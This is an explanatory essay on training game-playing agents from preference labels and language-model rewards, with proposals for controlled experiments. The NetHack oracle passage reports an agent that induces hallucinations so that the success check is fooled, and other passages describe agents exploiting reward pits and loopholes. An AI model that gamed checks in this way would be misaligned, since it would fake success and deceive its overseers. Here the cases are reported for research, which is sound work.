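A person has to write the rules and provide a program that recognises the places on the screen, which Lyu assumes is available. The agent also trained on the game's score. Even so, this result would be hard for comparisons to beat in the first room, because they would have to take less effort than writing down six places and the rules that connect them. The full level, with 24 rooms and limited keys, would take far more writing. Ms. Pac-Man would be even harder to describe, since the best route depends on the positions of four moving ghosts.

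### A language model as the labeller

Researchers can use a language model that has already learned much of the knowledge from text, rather than write it down themselves. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) did this with NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. NetHack has discrete actions and very long games. It displays short messages such as "The door opens." on 10 to 20 percent of its screens, and the researchers used these as captions.

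1. Agents at various stages of training on the game's score play NetHack, and the program stores about ten million observations.
2. The program draws 500,000 pairs from them.
3. Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, receives the two captions. The prompt asks it to summarise NetHack, analyse both captions, and choose the better one or neither.
4. A small reward model learns from these labels with the usual cross-entropy loss, and an answer of "neither" counts as a tie.
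5. A new agent trains on the learned reward, either alone or together with the game's own reward.

Llama 2 only has to recognise good events, and the agent learns how to bring them about through reinforcement learning. The language model does not receive the screen image or choose moves. The researchers also tried having a language model play the game directly, but it made no progress.

Agents trained only on Motif's learned reward earned a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both scored higher still. Other tasks gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward never succeeded, even with a standard curiosity bonus, while agents with the learned reward made significant progress. On the easier task of reaching the second level, the curiosity bonus eventually outperformed Motif.

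When Klissarov and colleagues gave every message the same reward, the agent was not competitive with Motif, so Motif's gain came from more than noticing messages.

### Rewards for what is likely to follow

Motif works when rewards are rare because Llama 2's answers favour events that can lead to later progress. The captions with the highest learned rewards describe events such as opening a door, finding a hidden passage and moving a boulder out of the way, which are useful mainly for what comes next. In one recorded answer, the model chose a caption that mentioned a staircase because stairs suggest a way deeper into the dungeon.

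The learned reward therefore resembles a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a situation. The agent is rewarded as soon as it opens the door and doesn't have to discover, hundreds of moves later, that doors lead to treasure. In Montezuma's Revenge, a labeller of this kind could prefer a clip of the explorer on a lower ladder to one of the explorer on the starting ledge, even if no clip had shown the explorer collecting the key. The number of informative pairs would then no longer depend on how often the agent scores.

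Treating a value as a reward brings back the danger that Marklund and colleagues described, where the agent stays in a promising place and never uses it. Motif limits this by dividing the learned reward $r$ for a message by the cube of $N$, the number of times the message has appeared in the current game:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{r}{N^3}.$$

A message's second appearance earns one eighth of the reward for its first, and its third earns one twenty-seventh, so its total reward never exceeds about 1.2 times the first. Without this reduction, the agent fell into endless loops, because the learned reward led it to seek armour and weapons that its available actions did not let it use. Motif also removes all rewards below the median to reduce noise from the language model's mistakes.

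An Atari version would need a different way to count, since the games display no such messages and two screens are rarely identical.

The most striking failure came in a task that rewards the agent for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, the agent succeeded about 30 percent of the time, the first meaningful progress on this task without demonstrations. But it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it could kill a yellow mould and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until the hallucination made that monster look like the oracle, and the program that checks for success counted this as finding the oracle.

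The loophole was in the task's own reward, but the agent trained on that reward alone never found it. The learned reward had apparently taught the agent to survive long enough to exploit the loophole. When the researchers stopped counting successes during hallucinations, the agent still found the real oracle, though less often. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give 26 examples of surprising AI behaviour, including an agent that used hallucinations to fake success. They argue that building on large pretrained models has not removed such failures and can make them worse.

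Rewording the prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning also changed the result, and the agent went down into the dungeon to look for the oracle as intended. The same rewording made no significant difference on the task of earning a high score. A researcher who uses a language model to label a narrow goal, such as collecting one key, should therefore try several prompts before drawing conclusions.

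### Comparing pictures instead of captions

In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4 pairs of screen images without captions, asked which was more interesting, and trained a reward model on the answers. One of their test environments was MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on NetHack, with discrete actions and pixel input. In one of the two tasks, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. In the other, it has to carry a key through a maze of rooms to a chest.

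These tasks are about as close to the first room of Montezuma's Revenge as any in this line of work, although they involve no jumping and the agent receives a signal showing whether it has the key. The learned reward rose just before the agent picked up the key, and again when it reached the door or chest with the key.

The learned reward alone was not enough. In the chest task, the agent often reached the chest with the key and then stayed beside it, because opening it would have ended the game and the reward for being there. Human labels had created the same kind of reward pit in Montezuma's Revenge.

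Sancaktar and colleagues added a bonus for situations in which several predictive models make different predictions about what will happen next. The bonus gets more weight once the agent reaches an interesting place, so the agent first goes to the chest and then tries something new there. With both rewards, the agent completed the two tasks more often than one that only explored uncertain situations, though neither agent saw the tasks' rewards.

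This exploration also produced a world model that helped a second agent learn the tasks from their true rewards. PPO, the standard algorithm, needed more than 20 million steps to succeed consistently in the key-and-door task, while the second agent needed roughly a hundredth of that. The difference is smaller if one also counts the 500,000 exploration steps.

The method partly reinforces tendencies in the play it starts from, so in Montezuma's Revenge it benefits from early recordings that include behaviour other than falling off the first ledge. GPT-4's labels were also less reliable when the image hid something important, which would happen in the game's dark rooms.

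### Famous games and unfamiliar ones

A language model may have been trained on a walkthrough of Montezuma's Revenge. Its labels could then lead an agent along a route that people had already written down, much as the demonstrations did in 2018. The same concern applies to NetHack. Llama 2 could describe the game's goal and many of its dangers, while an older model, FLAN-T5, described it as a first-person shooter. Motif also performed well when the prompt contained no hints about good play, so the goal must have come from Llama 2's training.

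Success on Montezuma's Revenge could depend on text that exists only for famous games, so it may not predict results on a new game. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants an agent that can finish a well-known game.

Sancaktar and colleagues tested how much a model needs to be told in advance. In a second environment, where a simulated robot arm handles objects on a desk, GPT-4 wrote its own description from an image before comparing other images. The agent then interacted with the objects about as often as it did when the researchers supplied the description. But drawers and buttons are familiar from everyday life, so the result doesn't show how well a model would judge a game with unfamiliar rules.

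Label quality also depends on the model. When Klissarov and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 on reaching the third dungeon level, larger models led to higher success rates. Llama 2's labelling mistakes, such as a general bias towards longer messages, are therefore probably a poor guide to how a current model would label.

### Whose preferences the labels express

Even accurate labels from a language model may not express what the user wants, but they can supply a common preference that nobody stated. NetHack gives the player a pet, which most people would prefer to spare, but the game's score makes killing it worthwhile. Agents trained on the score killed the pet 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 33.4 percent for agents trained on Motif's reward, though the Motif figure varied widely between runs.

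Klissarov and colleagues also changed the agent's behaviour by changing the prompt. An instruction to prefer collecting gold more than doubled the amount collected, and an instruction to prefer combat raised the number of kills by 150 percent. But the combat prompt also made the learned reward favour attacking the pet, overriding the language model's preference against doing so, which the original prompt had not stated.

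A language model can probably provide the preferences that most players share, such as wanting the key in Montezuma's Revenge. It can't predict that a particular user dislikes the storage area in Soni and colleagues' Minecraft task, although one sentence in the prompt might be enough to include this preference. Style preferences in Ms. Pac-Man are harder to put in a prompt. One user may want a cautious player and another may enjoy chasing ghosts at the last moment, and each might have to compare some clips personally to check whether the model's labels match their own.

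## Experiments that would settle the question

Most experiments so far have combined several of four difficulties: discrete actions, rare rewards, pixel input and goals that can be stated in a sentence. A clearer test would start with a game that preference learning can probably handle, such as Ms. Pac-Man, and vary one difficulty at a time.

Raw scores would be misleading, because most of the changes also affect an agent trained on the true score. Each version of the game therefore needs three average scores $J$: one for random play, one for an agent trained on the true score, and one for the same kind of agent trained on preferences. The useful number is the share of the possible improvement that the preference-trained agent achieves:

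$$S = \frac{J_{\text{pref}} - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{random}}}.$$

Suppose that with ordinary joystick actions, random play scores 300, an agent trained on the true score gets 3,300 and one trained on preferences gets 2,300, so $S$ is 0.67. With continuous controls, the scores might be 300, 2,300 and 1,600, which gives 0.65. The preference-trained agent lost 700 points, but $S$ barely changed, so almost all of that loss came from the harder controls.

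The measure doesn't work when the agent trained on the true score does no better than random play, which is the case for many agents in Montezuma's Revenge. Tests on that game therefore need an agent that can already collect keys when trained on that score, such as Lintunen and Machado's Wayfarer.

### Continuous and discrete controls

*CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) provides a version of the Atari games with continuous controls. The agent chooses an angle for the joystick, a distance from the centre, and a number for the button, and the software turns these three numbers into one of the usual 18 joystick events. The screens, rules and scores stay the same, so any two clips would get the same preference label in either version. Any difference in results between the versions would have to come from how the agent learns and explores.

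The learning algorithm can easily distort this comparison. After 200 million frames, soft actor-critic with continuous controls played Ms. Pac-Man about as well as DQN did with discrete ones, but it was far worse over all 60 games. A discrete version of soft actor-critic did worse still. Any difference between continuous soft actor-critic and DQN could therefore come from the actions or the algorithm. PPO is a better choice because it can handle both kinds of action. The discrete agent should also have all 18 actions, because the software normally limits Ms. Pac-Man to nine and the continuous version can't be limited in the same way.

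The opposite experiment gives a robot discrete actions. If each of 12 motors has three settings, there are 531,441 combinations, so the policy has to choose a setting for each motor separately. Farebrother and Castro mention a 2020 finding that discrete actions can improve performance on simulated robots. If preference learning worked as well with discrete actions as with continuous ones, discreteness would be a poor explanation for failures on games.

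### Rarer and more frequent rewards

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) edits Atari games by changing values in the emulator's memory. It also lets researchers replace a game's reward with a short program.

An experiment could multiply every reward in Ms. Pac-Man by ten but grant it only one time in ten, at random. The average value of each dot and ghost would stay the same, so the best strategy wouldn't change. If 30 percent of early clips contain a reward in the original game, about 3 percent would contain one in the modified game. Making rewards a hundred times larger and granting them one time in a hundred would lower the share to 0.3 percent. By the earlier formula, the expected number of informative pairs among 500 would fall from 210 in the original game to 29 in the first version and 3 in the second.

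The agent would still run into dots constantly, so this version tests rare rewards without making anything harder to reach. Another version could reward the agent only for clearing a distant corner, which adds an exploration problem. It would need a comparison agent trained on the true score, since such changes can also make ordinary training fail. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemies from Seaquest, the only way left to score was to rescue six divers, and PPO failed to learn even with access to the score.

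Montezuma's Revenge needs the opposite change. A researcher can give each place in the first room a number $\Phi$ that rises along the route to the key, and add this reward whenever the explorer moves from situation $s$ to $s'$:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This kind of shaping can't change which policies are best, so EPIC removes it. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, the rewards over a clip add up to roughly $\Phi$ at its end minus $\Phi$ at its start. A simulated labeller would then prefer the clip with more progress.

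If an agent can learn to fetch the key from these labels, the original labels failed mainly because they contained too little information. If it fails but an agent trained directly on $F$ succeeds, the comparisons themselves lose something important.

### Pixels and object positions

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) extracts a list of objects and their positions from the emulator's memory, so it doesn't need a separate vision program. Such programs can fail badly. SPACE, an established method for finding objects in images, scored 0.4 out of 100 on Ms. Pac-Man.

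The policy and the reward model can each take either the screen or object positions as input, so there are four combinations to test. Giving object positions to only one of them shows whether that one has trouble interpreting the screen.

Object information can help a great deal even without preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on Ms. Pac-Man with the true score, and it reached 3,174 points from ordinary screens and 7,188 from a stack of simplified images, each showing one type of object. A preference-trained agent might improve just as much without a better reward model, in which case $S$ would stay about the same.

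OCAtari counts walls as background, so its list of positions leaves out the maze. This could make navigation harder to learn, although the simplified images had no maze either and gave the best result. Researchers would also have to check that the list includes everything that earns points, since a reward model can't learn the value of a dot missing from its input.

### Clip labels and written goals

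To compare preference labels with written instructions, researchers should give each method the same amount of human time. One group could spend an hour judging 750 pairs of clips, a second could spend it writing and revising instructions, and a third could split the hour between the two. The hour should include time spent learning the game and watching the agent. No one should be in more than one group, because someone who has just judged 750 pairs knows the agent's mistakes and will write better instructions.

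Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour. A sentence about the key in Montezuma's Revenge might be more useful, but a program has to turn it into a reward. A language model could do this by judging clips or writing code. In the HackAtari experiments, ChatGPT 3.5 wrote a reward function for Seaquest from a description of the game and its objects, with 0.1 for reaching a diver and 0.05 for hitting an enemy. The time spent building the object list should appear separately in the results, since later users would not have to repeat that work.

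The test needs at least two goals. The written instructions should have the advantage on "Take the key, then open the door". Playing Ms. Pac-Man cautiously without wasting time is harder to define, so the labels are more likely to help there.

### Combining the changes

Each of the four factors has two basic settings, so there are $2^4 = 16$ versions of a game. With five runs of each version, or 80 in total, researchers can judge every factor by comparing the 40 runs at one setting with the 40 at the other. If they instead split the 80 runs evenly among a starting version and four versions with one change each, every comparison would have only 16 runs on each side.

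Testing every combination can also show whether one difficulty makes another worse. For example, a reward model might work with rare rewards when its input is object positions but not when its input is pixels. Simulated labellers could label most of these runs, with human labels reserved for a few important combinations.

### Controls

If an agent with labels and an exploration bonus finds the key, the bonus alone may explain its success, so another agent should get the same bonus, with the same weight, but no labels. The type of bonus also matters. Hou and colleagues explain that an agent rewarded for surprising observations can get stuck watching random noise, because noise never becomes predictable.

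Tests with demonstrations similarly need an agent that learns from the demonstrations alone. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether the labels improved on imitation.

Another control trains a reward model on the actual points scored in the labeled clips and uses it to predict rewards for the rest of the play. Comparing this with the usual reward model shows how much information is lost by recording only which clip was better. The control needs a reward model because 3,400 labels cover at most 0.34 percent of the play, and an agent that received the true score that rarely, with no reward otherwise, would be at a disadvantage.

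As in 2017 and 2018, researchers should hide the score and the ends of games. They should also leave the score out of the object lists. Hiding the ends of games may have unwanted effects, so Ms. Pac-Man should have a second version in which the agent can see when a game ends.

Researchers can use sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one, to prevent the agent from memorising one exact sequence of moves. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, set the probability of a repeat at 25 percent, following a protocol from 2018. Ibarz and colleagues instead started each game with up to 90 idle steps, so scores with sticky actions would not be directly comparable with theirs.

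A language model may have been trained on published walkthroughs of both games, so the experiments should include an unfamiliar version of each. HackAtari can change colours, swap Ms. Pac-Man's maze and start Montezuma's Revenge in a random part of the game. PPO agents scored 2,312 after training on the original maze and 2,228 after training on another, so the two mazes seem about equally hard to learn. But agents trained on the original maze scored 456 on the other one, so every agent would need to be retrained on the new maze.

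A current model may still recognise Ms. Pac-Man with new colours and walls. Researchers should ask the model to name the game and, if it can, replace more of the pictures.

### What to report

The main result should be the true score at the end of training, averaged over many games. Some researchers report the highest score reached during training instead. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that this choice could change results by more than the actual difference between two algorithms.

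For Montezuma's Revenge, the report should also give the number of rooms reached and the furthest point the agent gets to in the first room. These would distinguish an agent that dies beside the key from one that never leaves the starting ledge, which have very different problems but both score zero.

The share of ties early and late in training shows whether the labels contained enough information. With human labellers, two people should judge some of the same pairs. When ties are common, the two will often agree by chance. For example, if each independently calls a tie on 95 percent of pairs, they would agree about 90 percent of the time. Agreement on the pairs where at least one person chose a winner is therefore more informative.

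Finally, researchers should freeze each finished reward model and train a new agent on it, because earlier frozen models had loopholes that new agents could exploit.

### How many runs are enough

Five runs per condition, a common choice, is often too few. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two algorithms on a simulated running robot, with five runs each. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variance, gave a p-value of 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the two algorithms performed equally well.

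Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. On a set of 26 Atari games, ten runs per game were enough for reliable uncertainty ranges. But those ranges were based on 260 results, and a study of two games would have far fewer.

Dropping the extremes can also hide important results. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simple task on which DQN failed badly in about 5 percent of runs. Ten runs would miss this failure about 60 percent of the time, and dependable results required 20 to 30 runs. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rare runs might be the successful ones. On a set of robot tasks, *CRAX* (2026) found that uncertainty narrowed quickly up to five runs and then more slowly. On the hardest tasks, the uncertainty was still about 30 percent of the average after 20 runs because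 some agents learned nothing useful.

For Montezuma's Revenge, it makes sense to count the runs that learn to collect the key. Four conditions give six pairs to compare, so a common correction for multiple tests divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by six, giving 0.0083. With five runs per condition, Fisher's exact test, which compares success rates in small samples, gives a p-value below this threshold only if all five runs succeed in one condition and none in the other. With ten runs per condition, seven successes against none would be enough.

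Suppose Ms. Pac-Man scores have a standard deviation of 600 between runs in each of two conditions. With five runs per condition, the average scores would have to differ by about 875 points to reach statistical significance at the uncorrected 0.05 threshold. With 20 runs per condition, the required difference would fall to about 384 points.

Five runs are enough for a pilot study, but the most important comparisons should have at least 20. Computing time is a serious constraint. Each run of 200 million frames took Farebrother and Castro five to seven days on a 2016 graphics card, so 40 such runs would take 200 to 280 days on one card.

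### What the labels would cost

A pilot with human labellers could test four conditions on each game: labels alone, and labels combined with an exploration bonus, demonstrations or a written goal. The matching controls without labels add computing time but no labelling. With five runs per condition and 3,400 labels per run, the total is

$$2 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3{,}400 = 136{,}000 \text{ labels},$$

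or about 181 hours at 750 labels an hour. Twenty runs per condition would take about 725 hours.

Scheduling the labelling may be harder than finding enough hours for it. In 2018, people labelled new clips about every six hours. At that pace, each run would need about 42 sessions over ten days, averaging only six minutes each after the initial labels. One person could handle several runs at once.

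If the five runs of a condition shared one set of 3,400 labels, the whole pilot would need only 27,200 labels, or about 36 hours of labelling. But the runs would no longer be independent, because one labeller's misunderstanding could spoil all five, and the results would look more consistent than they should. Each run would also contribute only about a fifth of the clips, so a loophole that one agent found would appear in fewer comparisons and take longer to correct.

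A good compromise is to share only the 250 labels collected before training, when agents in the same condition play so similarly that their clips are nearly interchangeable. This saves 8,000 labels, or almost 11 hours, and later labels are still based on each agent's own play.

### Predictions to make in advance

Researchers should write down what each explanation predicts before they start, including how large a change in $S$ would matter. A threshold of 0.2 might be reasonable.

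| Explanation for failure | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions | $S$ is lower with discrete controls, in both games and robots | $S$ is about the same with both kinds of control |
| Too few informative labels | $S$ falls as Ms. Pac-Man's rewards become rarer; progress labels help in Montezuma's Revenge | $S$ stays high when only 3 in 500 early pairs are informative |
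| Poor exploration | A bonus without labels finds the key about as often as a bonus with labels | Labels lead to the key much more often with the same bonus |
| Learning from pixels | Object positions raise $S$, especially when the reward model receives them | Object positions raise all scores but leave $S$ unchanged |
| A goal better stated in words | Written instructions beat labels given equal human time, even in an unfamiliar-looking game | Labels match the instructions, or the instructions help only in the recognisable game |

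To reject an explanation, as in the last column, the whole uncertainty range for the change in $S$ should lie between −0.2 and 0.2. A statistical test that finds no difference is not enough, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

### Can a game with a score stand in for a task without one?

People need preference learning most when a task has no score, yet nearly all these measurements depend on one. Researchers who know the score can also adjust their method until the score rises, which would be impossible in a real application. And a goal that a program can score may be easier to learn than a goal such as moving naturally.

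Ibarz and colleagues chose Atari partly because its known scores let them measure performance objectively and run quick tests with simulated labels. Known scores also make it easier to trace the cause of a failure, which is the purpose of these experiments, but they don't resolve the worry about adjusting the method.

Researchers can reduce that problem by choosing all their settings on other games, such as Q\*bert and Private Eye, before starting on the two target games. A separate team could also use HackAtari to define a new goal for Ms. Pac-Man, such as clearing the left half of the maze first. The team would explain the goal to the labellers but keep the scoring program secret until training ended.

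The objection about simple goals is harder to answer. Researchers should include at least one goal that no program scores, such as cautious play, and have people who gave no labels compare the finished agents. If the methods with the highest game scores also do best with these judges, the score is a reasonable stand-in for their judgment. If the methods rank differently, even a high score in Montezuma's Revenge would be weak evidence that a method can teach goals nobody knows how to score.
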